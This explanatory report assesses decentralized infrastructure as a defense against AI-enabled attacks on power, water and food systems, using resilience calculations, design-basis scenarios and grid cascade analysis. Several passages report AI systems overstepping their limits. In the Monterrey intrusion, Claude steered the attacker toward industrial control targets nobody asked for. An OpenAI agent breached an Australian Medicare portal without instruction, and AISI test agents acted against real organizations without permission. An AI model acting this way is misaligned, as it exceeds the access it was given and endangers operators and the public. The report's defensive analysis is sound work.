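# Decentralized infrastructure as a defense against AI-enabled attacks on power, water and food

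## What decentralized infrastructure means and why it is proposed as a defense

Decentralized infrastructure supplies a service such as electricity, water or food from many smaller units instead of a few large ones. Military researchers, energy analysts and, more recently, people concerned about artificial intelligence have proposed it as a protection against attack. The current version of the proposal addresses AI-enabled attacks, which are cyberattacks in which an AI model does a substantial part of the work, under human direction or on its own. Supporters argue that if such attacks become cheap and common, a city should not depend on a single control room, and its hospitals and water pumps should have supplies that keep running when the wider system is down.

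### How power, water and food reach their users

In a conventional grid, large power stations feed high-voltage transmission lines, substations lower the voltage, and local lines carry the power to buildings. Generators across a whole region turn in step. The wires store almost no energy, so operators must match supply to demand from second to second, and a large mismatch can black out places far from the original fault.

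A city waterworks treats water at a central plant and pumps it through pipes and into storage tanks, which keep the taps running for a while after the pumps stop. The United States has over 153,000 drinking water systems and 16,500 wastewater systems, according to *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Hinchman, 2026), testimony to Congress from its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

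Food passes through more businesses. The US sector has about 1.9 million farms, over 700,000 restaurants and more than 220,000 registered manufacturing, processing and storage sites, according to *Food and Agriculture Sector*, an overview by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Wholesalers and their warehouses link many farms and factories to shops.

All three services rely on operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. A sensor takes a measurement, a controller compares it with a target, and an actuator moves something. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2024) gives the example of valves on an oil pipeline. The controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer. In a waterworks, a PLC might start a pump when the level in a tank falls too low. On the grid, OT reports voltages to the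 control room and opens and closes breakers, the heavy switches that connect and disconnect lines. In the food chain, it runs cold stores, processing lines and some irrigation. Food distribution also depends on ordinary business computers, so an attacker can interrupt deliveries without touching any OT. *Hackers Are Targeting US Farms and Food Companies* reports that the grocery wholesaler United Natural Foods shut down its whole online ordering platform after a cyberattack in June 2025.

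Operational technology (OT) was once hard to reach from outside because early systems stood alone and ran on specialized hardware and software, according to the 2023 guide to OT security from NIST, the US standards institute. Operators later connected these systems to business networks, allowed remote access and moved to standard computers. An intruder who gets in may now be able to change commands, disable alarms or show operators false readings. NIST advises designers to design systems that can step down from full automation to closer human control and then to manual operation. In November 2023, after a group affiliated with Iran hacked a Pennsylvania water system, workers halted pumping at one station and ran the system by hand.

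### Three meanings of decentralization

"Decentralized" can describe where equipment is located, who controls it, or who supplies the equipment and its software. People often use the word without saying which they mean, but whether decentralization offers any protection depends on which kind it is.

Suppose 100,000 houses have solar panels on their roofs. Each house has an inverter, which converts the panels' output into the alternating current used on the grid. One company made all the inverters, and it monitors, adjusts and updates them through its own cloud service. With five kilowatts on each roof, the fleet can produce 500 megawatts in full sun, as much as a sizeable power station. The fleet is physically decentralized, so a storm or a bomb would destroy only a small part of it. But anyone who takes over the cloud service can control all 500 megawatts by sending a command to every inverter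 at once, and any flaw in the software is present in every inverter. Around 2018, Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, described the work of the Dutch researcher Willem Westerhof, who had found numerous vulnerabilities in solar inverters and theorized that a coordinated attack on enough of them could bring down a grid.

American waterworks are decentralized in both location and control, since thousands of separate bodies run them, but their equipment is less varied than their ownership. According to Hinchman, federal agencies warned in April 2026 that Iran-affiliated groups were targeting technologies commonly used by water systems. Separate owners who buy the same controller can all have the same weakness. If that weakness makes several units fail together, engineers call it a common-cause failure.

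*Brittle Power* (Lovins and Lovins, 1982), a study of American energy security, divided decentralization more finely, into eight dimensions. Several concern the equipment: the size of each unit, how widely the units are scattered, how they are connected and how near they are to their users. Others concern people, including whether users can control the system, understand it or do without a particular provider. Lovins and Lovins pointed out that local fuel dealers offer only a narrow choice if they all rely on similar wholesalers. The same is true of solar installers who all fit one company's inverter.

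A microgrid can be decentralized in all three ways, but is not necessarily. *Microgrids R&D Strategic Plan* (Jhala, Arnold and colleagues, 2026) gives the US Department of Energy's definition of a microgrid as a group of connected loads and generators, within clear electrical boundaries, that acts as one controllable unit toward the main grid. It can run connected to that grid or separate from it, which is called islanding. Princeton University's microgrid islanded when Hurricane Sandy struck in 2012 and kept the campus powered for two days. Islanding separates the power lines, while isolation, as used here, means cutting the control system off from outside networks and suppliers. A microgrid that can island may be unable to isolate. If its controller needs a login from a distant server, an attacker who disables the server may also disable the islanded microgrid.

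### Measuring resilience

Resilience is the ability to limit the loss of service during a disruption and to restore it quickly. Michel Bruneau and colleagues proposed a way to put a number on it in 2003, in work on earthquakes. Let Q(t) be the service delivered at time t, as a percentage of normal. The loss is the area between the normal level and the actual one:

Loss = ∫ (100 − Q(t)) dt

The integral runs from the moment service drops to the moment it is fully restored. A smaller area means greater resilience.

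Suppose an attack cuts off a town's only power supply for ten hours, and service then returns at a steady rate over the next ten. The loss is 100 × 10 for the blackout plus half of 100 × 10 for the recovery, or 1,500 percent-hours, which equals 15 hours with no power. The table compares this with a town whose local units keep 40% of the service going.

| Town | Lowest service | Time at lowest | Recovery time | Loss |
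|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central supply only | 0% | 10 hours | 10 hours | 1,500 percent-hours |
| With local units | 40% | 10 hours | 10 hours | 900 percent-hours |
| With local units, slow repair | 40% | 10 hours | 30 hours | 1,500 percent-hours |

In the last row, technicians have to visit and clean each local device before it can rejoin the system, and the extra time cancels the whole gain.

The area covers only one event, so a designer also has to consider how often such events happen. If local units cut the loss to 900 percent-hours but their extra devices let attackers succeed twice as often, the town loses 1,800 percent-hours in the time it would otherwise have lost 1,500. The measure also weights every kilowatt-hour equally. Forty percent of normal supply is far more useful if it reaches the critical load, the demand that must be met in an emergency, such as that of a hospital ward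 or a water pump, so it makes sense to calculate the loss for that load separately.

### Where the proposal came from

The engineer Paul Baran first developed the idea rigorously at the RAND Corporation, in work for the US Air Force. In *On Distributed Communications*, Baran (1964) asked how several hundred communication stations could keep communicating after an enemy attack. In a star-shaped network, every message passes through a hub, so destroying the hub stops all communication between stations. Baran used "decentralized" for several stars joined together, which an enemy could still break by destroying a few hubs. He favored a mesh, which he called "distributed". Each station was linked to several neighbors and routed messages itself, so there was no central control point to destroy.

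Baran tested the mesh by simulating attacks on a grid of 324 stations. He counted a station as surviving only if it was intact and still connected to the largest remaining group. With about three times the minimum number of links, very heavy attacks cut off almost none of the intact stations, and adding more links helped little.

Much of this protection came from the number of weapons an attack required. By Baran's figures, an enemy whose weapons each had an even chance of destroying their target would need 288 of them, or nine per link, for a better than 90% chance of cutting a network in two across 32 links. In a software attack, by contrast, someone who has found a flaw in one device can use it against every identical device with little extra effort. Two years earlier, in *On Distributed Communications Networks*, Baran (1962) had stated that spare parts bring an exponential gain only if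 whatever disrupts them strikes each one more or less independently, a condition that a fleet of devices with shared software does not meet.

Amory and Hunter Lovins applied the idea to energy in *Brittle Power*, which began as a study for the US government's civil defense agency. They traced the weakness of the American system to its few large units, long supply lines, generators that must run in step, and lack of storage. They proposed small, dispersed and varied units that could share power in normal times and work alone in a crisis. They put efficiency first, because a local generator that covers only a small part of a town's demand might cover most of it if the town wasted less energy. One of their examples was Holyoke, Massachusetts, which escaped the Northeast blackout of 1965 by disconnecting from the regional grid and running on its own gas turbine.

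That example shows that a city can disconnect from the grid and run on its own power, but nobody was attacking the turbine. *Fracturing the Soft-Tech Fix*, a review of the book in the libertarian magazine Reason, treated it as advocacy because Amory Lovins was already a leading champion of conservation and small-scale solar power. Some of the claims did go too far. In *Energy Policies for Resilience and National Security*, the government report behind the book, Lovins wrote that a dispersed, diverse and efficient system would "make major failures impossible". The book was more careful on a point about computers that now looks important. It does say that spreading data over many connected machines makes it easier for hackers to get in and read it.

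Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, connected decentralization with the risks of AI in *My techno-optimism* (2023) and returned to it in *d/acc* (2025), which stands for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. Buterin wants people to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, and to choose those that do not give more power to a central authority, which could itself become the danger. Infrastructure is a small part of this program. Buterin calls solar power and batteries "amazing for decentralization and physical resilience" but does not make an engineering case for them. He also makes a more specific suggestion, which is to hold equipment owners legally liable if an AI takes over their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe. This would give them a reason to secure it.

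The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from AI safety researchers, who argued that if very powerful AI is only a few years away, there is no time to build all these defenses, and governments must slow the dangerous work too. This seems a serious problem for infrastructure, which usually takes years to plan and build. A partial answer comes from Lovins and Lovins, who wrote that a simple small device can go through many generations in the time it takes to build one prototype of a large one.

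### The argument and the case against it

Put as claims that someone could check, the argument for decentralization has five premises:

1. AI makes attacks on infrastructure cheaper, so that more people can attempt them and more targets are worth the effort.
2. Separate units limit the damage. An intruder who takes over one cannot easily take over the rest.
3. Islands work when needed. They disconnect, carry the critical load and last until the main supply returns.
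4. The new weaknesses that come with many small devices do not cancel the gain.
5. The cost is acceptable, compared with the losses avoided and with what the same money would achieve in a central system.

The second, third and fourth premises must all be true, because the failure of any one can eliminate the benefit. The first is less critical, because local supplies also help during storms and equipment failures, and many microgrids, including Princeton's, were built mainly to save money on electricity. If AI changed little, some of these projects would still be worth building, though security would be a weaker reason for them.

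Opponents have two good arguments. The first is that large operators defend themselves better. A security team costs much the same whether it protects ten thousand customers or a million, so a big utility can afford people and monitoring that a small one cannot. The water sector, which Hinchman calls "large and decentralized", is an example. Many water utilities are short of staff and have not taken basic steps such as changing default passwords, and smaller ones may be unable to afford replacements for old equipment that cannot run modern protections. Security rules can also leave out small systems. Around 2018 the mandatory security standards for the North American grid did not cover microgrids or smart meters, according to William Sanders, a grid security researcher interviewed by Communications of the ACM. The second argument is that decentralization gives attackers more points of entry,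 which even the EIS Council, a group that promotes decentralized energy, concedes.

This is strong evidence against dividing control among many poorly funded organizations, but weaker evidence against dispersing the equipment, since one large utility can own fifty microgrids and protect them all with the same expert staff. That utility would have to keep attackers from reaching all fifty through its central systems. It is hard to establish how much better large utilities fare, because the United States is still developing national reporting requirements for cyber incidents and nobody knows how many have occurred.

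The other argument is that large systems share reserves. Imagine ten towns that each need one 10-megawatt generator. If the towns are separate, each must buy a spare to survive a breakdown, for a total of twenty generators. If they are connected, eleven are enough to cover the loss of any one. Lovins and Lovins accepted that connection has this kind of advantage, and the EIS Council expects heavy industry and dense cities to go on needing large power stations. The saving depends on breakdowns happening one at a time. An attack that disables four of the eleven generators at once leaves the connected towns 30 megawatts short.

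Few serious proposals would give up the shared reserves of a central system. A microgrid normally stays connected to the main grid and separates only in an emergency, so its owner pays for local equipment as well as a share of the main grid. The fair comparison is between that extra spending and spending the same amount to protect the central system with better monitoring, spare parts and staff who can run it by hand.

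## Deciding which AI-enabled attacks to design against

Engineers who build a flood wall start by settling how high a flood it must hold back, and they accept the risk of anything higher. A water or power system that has to withstand cyberattacks needs the same kind of written assumption, which engineers call a design basis. "Secure against AI" is not one, because nobody could build to it or test it. Six entries make the assumption specific enough to use:

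- Attacker: the skill, money and patience of whoever is behind the attack, and the AI models they can use.
- Access: where the attacker starts, such as the open internet, an office computer inside the utility or a contractor's remote login.
- Sites hit at once: one pumping station, for example, or every station with the same controller.
- Speed: the time from the first foothold to the first effect on equipment, which is all the time defenders have to react.
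- Duration: how long the service stays down. This depends on the repair as much as on the attack.
- Physical effect: whether the attacker wants equipment to stop, to run wrongly while the screens look normal, or to break.

The value of decentralization depends most on how many sites an attacker can reach. Fifty separate pumping stations protect a city well against an attacker who can reach one or two of them, but hardly at all against one who can reach all fifty. The attacker's speed determines who can respond. A small utility has time to call in outside help if an intruder needs a week to get from an office computer to the pumps, but if the intruder needs only an hour, the site must disconnect automatically or on the authority of whoever is on shift.

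Past attacks give minimum values for these entries because such attacks can happen again. Laboratory tests give some idea of how much worse the next attack could be.

### What AI has done in real attacks

In January 2026 an unidentified attacker broke into the office network of the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey, Mexico. The attacker also broke into several other Mexican public bodies between December 2025 and February 2026. The security firm Gambit recovered a large collection of the attacker's files, and *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial cybersecurity firm Dragos, describes the contents of over 350 of them.

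Commercial AI models did much of the technical work. Anthropic's Claude planned the intrusion and wrote the tools, including a 17,000-line program that it corrected as parts failed. OpenAI's GPT models processed the stolen data and wrote it up in Spanish. While surveying the office network, Claude found a server running an industrial gateway, which passes data between control systems and office computers. The attacker had not asked for operational technology (OT), according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*, but Claude identified the server and recommended it as a priority target. It then made two rounds of automated password guesses, all of which failed, and the attacker went back to stealing data. Dragos found no evidence that anyone had reached the control system.

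The attacker had no known interest in pumps but found the route to them within hours, so the "attacker" entry should cover more than groups that specialize in industrial sabotage. However, the login kept the attacker out, which counts in favor of ordinary defenses.

The second case involves the controllers themselves. In August 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA published advisory AA26-231A, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*. Attackers were using AI to write scripts for a common family of programmable logic controllers (PLCs) and disguising the scripts as monitoring tools. They looked for internet-accessible controllers with outdated software, default passwords or other weak protection. The scripts let them read and change a controller's memory and its program. Energy, water, and food and agriculture were among the most targeted sectors. The agencies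 noted that some owners may not know their controllers are exposed, because an outside contractor has remote access to them.

The agencies did not name the attackers but judged that they were probably learning about their targets in order to disrupt them later. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools* (Greig, 2026) adds that dozens of water utilities in at least 12 states had reported intrusions two weeks earlier. Brian Proctor, head of the industrial security firm Frenos, told Greig that operators should plan for losing control of a PLC, with the physical process "running in a state nobody in the control room can see."

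Physical harm has been small so far. *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (Sabin, 2026) describes changes in water pressure and precautionary boil-water notices in some American towns. It also cites a Telegraph report that Iran-backed hackers shut down a British power plant for four days, with no effect on the country's wider supply. The type of plant and the devices involved remain unknown.

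### What AI models have done in tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated networks called cyber ranges and lets models attack them. Its range "The Last Ones" imitates a small corporate network. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

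"Cooling Tower" is closer to this report's subject because it is a 7-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Mythos Preview failed it in April, but it got stuck in the part of the test range made up of ordinary office computers, so the failure is little evidence of how well it can attack industrial equipment. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer version of the same model completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. With so few attempts, a result of 3 in 10 is compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

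AISI's latest published test used a harder corporate network called Zero Energy, not an industrial one. The network had strong security controls, and its builders had not deliberately left a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, and took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra.

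*AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) describes tests by the consulting firm Booz Allen in its isolated operational technology (OT) laboratory. AI models met every objective in eight scenarios and moved physical equipment. Starting from a break-in at the edge of the network, they reached an industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. This is the best evidence that models can attack more than office networks, though a purpose-built laboratory may be simpler than a working plant.

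Frenos tested planning instead of execution by giving ten models information about industrial targets and asking for the steps needed to reach a given objective. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports nearly 17,000 tests, of which 2,520 called for a complete attack plan. Three models produced a successful plan in roughly 90% of attempts. Three others that Frenos also considered frontier models succeeded in only 17.9% to 31.9% of attempts, less than the 36.2% of the best foreign model with freely downloadable weights. The best American model of that kind succeeded in 5.2%. Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders cannot check what separates the strong ones from the weak. An attacker would also still have to carry out the plan, and equipment may not behave as its documentation suggests.

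### What the tests leave out

AISI's two earlier ranges had no active defenders and did not penalize models for setting off alarms. Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers, but it had no security staff, and no person or AI system responded to the intrusion. A misconfigured router also let the models skip an early stage of the attack, Zorz notes, and AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse.

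In Booz Allen's tests, countermeasures designed for AI attackers cut their success by more than 95%, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Report Finds AI Model Can Run Full Intrusion Unaided*. Booz Allen sells defensive products, so it has an interest in that figure. Even if the figure is right, it applies to each attempt, and AI makes it easy to try many times. If countermeasures cut an attack's chance of success from 90% to 4.5%, an attacker who can make 20 independent attempts still has about a 60% chance of getting in at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because a failed one can alert the defenders and lead them to close the route. The benefit of good defenses therefore depends on whether anyone notices the failed attempts, and a small utility with no security staff may not.

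Physical safeguards are the other large omission. A spring-loaded relief valve opens at a set pressure whatever the controller does. Stored water keeps the taps running for a while, and a worker can open a breaker by hand. These safeguards can keep an intrusion from causing an outage, though they don't prevent the intrusion itself. Safeguards that run on software are less certain. The Siemens models under attack in advisory AA26-231A include safety controllers, which are meant to shut equipment down before it becomes dangerous. A cautious designer will count only the safeguards that would still work if an attacker had taken over every networked controller.

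Other features of the tests make models look weaker than they are. AISI expected Mythos Preview to do better with a larger computing budget. Frenos used a simple setup to guide its models, and its technical chief, Harry Thomas, told Sabin that a better one could have given them more of an advantage. A skilled person working with the model could also improve the results, but AISI did not measure this in Zero Energy.

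### Old weaknesses or new capabilities

Specialists who study real incidents mostly think that AI has cut the time and expertise needed to exploit existing weaknesses. Dragos found that Claude quickly applied well-known techniques in the Monterrey intrusion, and found no new industrial ones. The attackers in the Siemens campaign relied on known flaws and poor passwords. Markus Mueller of the security firm Nozomi Networks told Sabin that attackers once might have had to obtain a device or study its manuals before they could target it. Alspach (2026), in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats*, reports that rare equipment used to be safer because few attackers would bother to learn it, but that this protection weakens as each target takes less effort to attack.

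If that is the whole threat, the best response is mostly to take controllers off the internet, change default passwords and install updates. Large utilities are better able to do this, so the case for decentralization would be weaker.

There is also evidence of new capabilities. In Zero Energy, the models formed hypotheses about the systems they faced, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests in which models had to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of the hard tasks, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, though neither solved any in the top category, "Elite". OODA Loop's *OpenAI's Astra becomes its first AI model with critical hacking abilities* reports that OpenAI concluded Astra had reached the "Critical" level in its safety framework. A model can reach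 that level by finding unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems, and building working attacks on them, without human help.

Part of the disagreement comes from timing. The Monterrey intrusion ended before AISI published its first results for Mythos Preview in April, and the Astra models came later still. Dragos's conclusion describes what attackers had done with the models of early 2026, so it is a poor guide to what they could do with the models available in December.

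Not knowing how a plant works may still hold attackers back, as Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) argues. An attacker can stop a pump with little understanding, but bursting a pipe or ruining a turbine requires knowing how the process behaves and which protections will activate. The security company Kaspersky expects this barrier to weaken too, because industrial firms are feeding their own technical problems to public AI models.

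On this evidence, a designer should assume that attackers can get into a fully updated office network and stop equipment they reach. Lasting physical damage is less likely, and it makes sense to assume that only the best-prepared attackers can cause it. Assuming that office networks can be breached favors some decentralization, since updates and passwords cannot protect a central plant against a previously unknown flaw. It also makes common-cause failures a greater concern where sites share equipment.

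The design basis also has to allow for AI progress during construction. AISI estimates the length of task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that a model can complete 80% of the time. In February 2026 it calculated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months. If that trend held for a two-year building project, the length would grow about 34-fold. AISI warns that its curve is not a forecast, but the newest models at the time were well above it. Developers' restrictions on their best models delay attackers somewhat. An AISI comparison found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, though AISI cautions that they may take longer to match the latest jumps. A delay of months, or even a few years, makes little difference for an asset that will last for decades.

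### AI agents that intrude without being told to

An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with little supervision, can also break into a system that nobody asked it to enter. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of the breach until September (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

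In another case, agents running at AISI took sustained action against real people and organizations without permission during a routine cyber test. AISI later examined why one model, Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software or a supplier the target trusts. In AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorized attacks of this kind more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

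The Medicare portal held data but controlled no machinery, so the breach is evidence about access, not physical effects. But an agent can cause harm without intending to. Industrial systems can react badly to unexpected traffic, as Sabin points out, and even a failed intrusion could interrupt a service. An agent only exploring a network might stop a controller by accident.

This changes two entries in the design basis. The attacker may have no motive, so the designer cannot assume that a small town is too unimportant to be a target. The agent may also already have legitimate access, because the utility or its supplier installed it. If one company's agent manages 500 microgrids, any fault that makes the agent misbehave could affect all of them, even if their equipment comes from many manufacturers.

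### Three cases to carry through the design

The table fills in the six entries for three attacks. The values are planning assumptions that a designer should adjust to local conditions.

| Entry | One site | Many similar sites | Long regional outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | A criminal with a commercial or downloadable model, or an AI agent acting on its own | A state-backed group after months of preparation | A state, during an international crisis |
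| Access | The utility's office network | A flaw in a shared controller, or one supplier's remote login | The control systems of several grid operators |
| Sites hit at once | 1 | Every site with that controller or supplier | The main power supply of a whole region |
| Speed | Under an hour | All sites within an hour of each other | Minutes |
| Duration | 4 days | 10 days | 3 weeks |
| Physical effect | Equipment stops | Equipment stops or runs on false settings | Large equipment breaks, and phone and internet service fail |

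The one-site case most resembles what has already happened. Its speed allows for Booz Allen's 16 minutes, and its duration matches the reported shutdown in Britain. Dispersed equipment helps most in this case. Losing one site cuts off all the treated water in a city with a single treatment works, but only a tenth of it in a city with ten equal plants. A well-defended central works might avoid the loss altogether, so a fair comparison has to include each design's chance of keeping the attacker out.

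Physical dispersal alone gives little protection against an attack on many similar sites. How long the outage lasts depends on the repair work. If 200 pumping stations need cleaning and testing, and ten crews can each finish two a day, the last station returns after ten days. Doubling the number of stations without hiring more crews doubles the time. There is good evidence that attackers work at this scale. The Siemens campaign targeted one family of controllers across several industries, and SANS, a security training organization, warns that breaking into one supplier can give an attacker leverage over dozens of operators. A group called ELECTRUM has already attacked distributed energy systems in Poland, according to Process Online's *OT cyber adversaries increasing real-world impact* (2026).

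The long regional outage has the weakest evidence behind it, since none of the attacks described above came close to causing one. Its three-week length was chosen to outlast the fuel and treatment chemicals a site is likely to have in store. It is on the list because a storm or a war could produce the same conditions, and because it is the hardest test of whether an island can last. In this scenario, the local units start undamaged but have to run without the main grid, their suppliers' cloud services or deliveries from outside the region.

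An attacker who could cause the long outage might well disable the local units too. Designing for both at once costs much more, and a small utility may reasonably decide not to. It should then record the combination as an accepted risk, so that the hospital and the town's emergency planners know not to rely on the local supply if both happen.

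## Tracing how one failure would spread

After identifying which sites an attacker might hit, a designer needs to estimate how many customers would lose service. There may be none if other equipment has enough spare capacity to take over. But losing one part can overload or disable others, which engineers call a cascading failure, so the outage may reach far more customers than those sites supply. Failures spread through the same links that let neighboring units back each other up, so the case for decentralization depends partly on how connected the units remain.

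### How a grid failure cascades

A cascade usually begins when a protective device disconnects, or "trips", a line, transformer or generator. The cause may be a fault, such as a short circuit, or an attacker's command. The power that had been flowing through the lost part immediately divides among all the available paths according to their electrical properties, so even a distant line may pick up some of it.

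A line that carries too much current heats up and sags. It may then touch a tree and short out, or its protective equipment may disconnect it. Either way, its load shifts again, onto fewer lines. The North American blackout of August 14, 2003 spread from a grid in Ohio to one in Michigan and then to Ontario and New York, as Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht recount in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011).

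If enough lines trip, the grid breaks into pieces, and each piece must balance its own supply and demand. Where generation falls short, the generators slow down and the frequency drops. Generators then disconnect to avoid damage, which makes the shortage worse. The usual defense is automatic load shedding, which cuts off some customers to keep the power on for the rest.

Voltage can also fail, by going too low or too high. It depends on reactive power, the part of an alternating current that moves back and forth without delivering energy. Supplying reactive power raises the local voltage, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Generators disconnect when the voltage strays too far, and the grid then loses any voltage control they were providing.

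Connecting power lines can prevent an outage or make it larger. For example, three lines might each carry 60 megawatts (MW) to a city that uses 180 MW. When one line trips, each of the others must carry 90 MW. If their limits are 85 MW, both trip and the city loses all 180 MW, but if their limits are 100 MW, nobody loses power. If the city were instead split into three separate islands with one line each, it would lose 60 MW when a line tripped, whatever the limits of the other lines.

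With n equally loaded lines, each needs spare capacity of at least 1/(n − 1) of its normal load to survive the loss of one. That is a half for three lines and a ninth for ten. Grid operators normally plan for the loss of any single element, a rule called N-1, but an attacker may disable more than one. To survive the loss of k lines at once, each remaining line needs spare capacity of at least k/(n − k) of its normal load. Tripping two of the three lines puts 180 MW on the last, three times its usual load.

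Load shedding changes the comparison. Two lines with 85 MW limits can carry 170 MW between them, so cutting off 10 MW of demand before they trip keeps the rest supplied.

| Design | Supply lost if one line trips | Supply lost if two lines trip |
|---|---|---|
| Connected, 85 MW limits, no shedding | 180 MW | 180 MW |
| Connected, 100 MW limits, no shedding | 0 MW | 180 MW |
| Connected, 85 MW limits, fast shedding | 10 MW | 95 MW |
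| Connected, 100 MW limits, fast shedding | 0 MW | 80 MW |
| Three islands | 60 MW | 120 MW |

With fast load shedding, the connected city does better than the islands in every case. But shedding has to happen before the lines trip, and an attacker inside the control system may be able to block it. Permanent islands need no command to stay separate. A city could also run connected and split only when a line trips, as a microgrid does, but then the split has to happen in time.

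### The Iberian blackout of April 28, 2025

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power at 12:33 on April 28, 2025. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate, and its *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) describes the sequence of events. The time of the final collapse comes from Digital Substation, a trade publication.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
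| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of wind and solar generation trips in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW of solar generation trips in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW of wind and solar generation trips in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls, and Iberian generators lose step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |
| 12:33:29 | Total blackout |

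The problem was excessive voltage. In the half hour before the blackout, operators had been damping oscillations, swings of power back and forth across the grid. Their measures worked but left some lines lightly loaded, which pushed the voltage up. Most of Spain's renewable plants ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. Each plant that tripped stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and tripped more plants.

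Several safeguards failed to stop this. Some conventional power stations did not control voltage as required. Operators manually switched Spain's shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power. About 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32, and there was no time to connect the rest. Spain also let its 400-kilovolt grid run at up to 435 kilovolts, while Portugal's limit was 420. Spain's higher limit left little margin before generators began to disconnect.

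The three large trips removed 2,010 MW of generation. Digital Substation puts unserved demand at 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal, a combined total nearly 16 times the generation lost in those trips. Operators' calculations that morning had shown that the system was N-1 secure, meaning it could withstand the loss of any single component.

Automatic load shedding started in both countries but could not keep the grid running. Shedding corrects a shortage of power, but when voltage is too high, disconnecting customers can raise it further by reducing the load on the lines. A designer who relies on shedding, as in the three-line example, therefore has to check voltage separately.

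Spain's solar and wind plants were physically dispersed, but many tripped together because they handled voltage in the same way. Some had protection settings that made them disconnect too readily. Solar installations smaller than 1 MW also tripped in large numbers, and local network companies could not see their output in real time. The blackout does not show that renewable power is unsafe. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the panel's finding that even much more inertia, the steadying effect of heavy spinning machines, would not have kept Iberia in step with Europe. The panel attributed the blackout to technical and regulatory failings, not to a cyberattack.

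The separation from France protected the rest of the continent, where the only significant effect was a brief disturbance in southwest France, but Iberia itself still went dark in 2025. *SPARC* (2026), a study of how power failures reach internet facilities, compares this event with two earlier separations. Italy also went dark after it separated in 2003. When the European grid broke into three islands in 2006, all three kept power after shedding load. Separation can stop a failure from spreading into or out of a region, but the separated region keeps power only if it can control its own frequency and voltage.

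### An attack that did not spread

The British power plant shutdown in July 2026 ended very differently. *Iran-backed hackers shut down UK power plant for four days* (Tracey, 2026) describes the target as a small-scale generator whose name has not been made public. The government said the country's energy system was never at risk, according to BBC reporting quoted in Slashdot's *Iran-linked Cyberattackers Shut Down a UK Power Plant for Four Days* (2026).

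This matches the three-line example when the limits are 100 MW. A national grid carries enough reserve to lose a large power station, so losing a small one for four days makes no difference to customers elsewhere. The case supports the claim that small units limit the damage from one intrusion. It also shows that connection is valuable, because other generators on the grid replaced the missing output. A town that depended on that plant alone would have had a four-day blackout.

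This evidence is thin, though, because it comes from newspapers and a short government statement, and nobody has published the plant's size or explained how the attackers got in. Townsend (2026) reports concern in *Iran-Linked Hackers Shut Down UK Power Plant for Four Days* that attackers could repeat the method across Britain's distributed energy infrastructure. If each small plant produced 20 MW, they would have to stop 100 of them to remove as much generation as Spain lost in its three large trips. Stopping them one at a time would be difficult, but stopping them all would not be if they shared a weakness. Markus Mueller of Nozomi Networks told Sabin with "medium confidence" that the same group was behind this attack and the intrusions at American water utilities.

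### Mapping what each service depends on

Power failures also spread into other services. The Iberian blackout paralyzed telecommunications, railway stations, airports and shops, according to El País, as quoted by Carbon Brief, though hospitals kept running. To predict such effects, a designer lists what each service needs to run, how long its reserves last and what it needs to restart. The reserves in this table are assumptions for an imaginary town.

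| Service | Needs to keep running | Reserve | Needs to restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Fuel, control signals | None | A generator that can start alone, contact between crews |
| Phones | Power | 8 hours of battery | Power |
| Water | Power, treatment chemicals | 12 hours in tanks | Power, staff |
| Fuel deliveries | Power for depot pumps, phones for orders | 3 days in customers' tanks | Power, phones |

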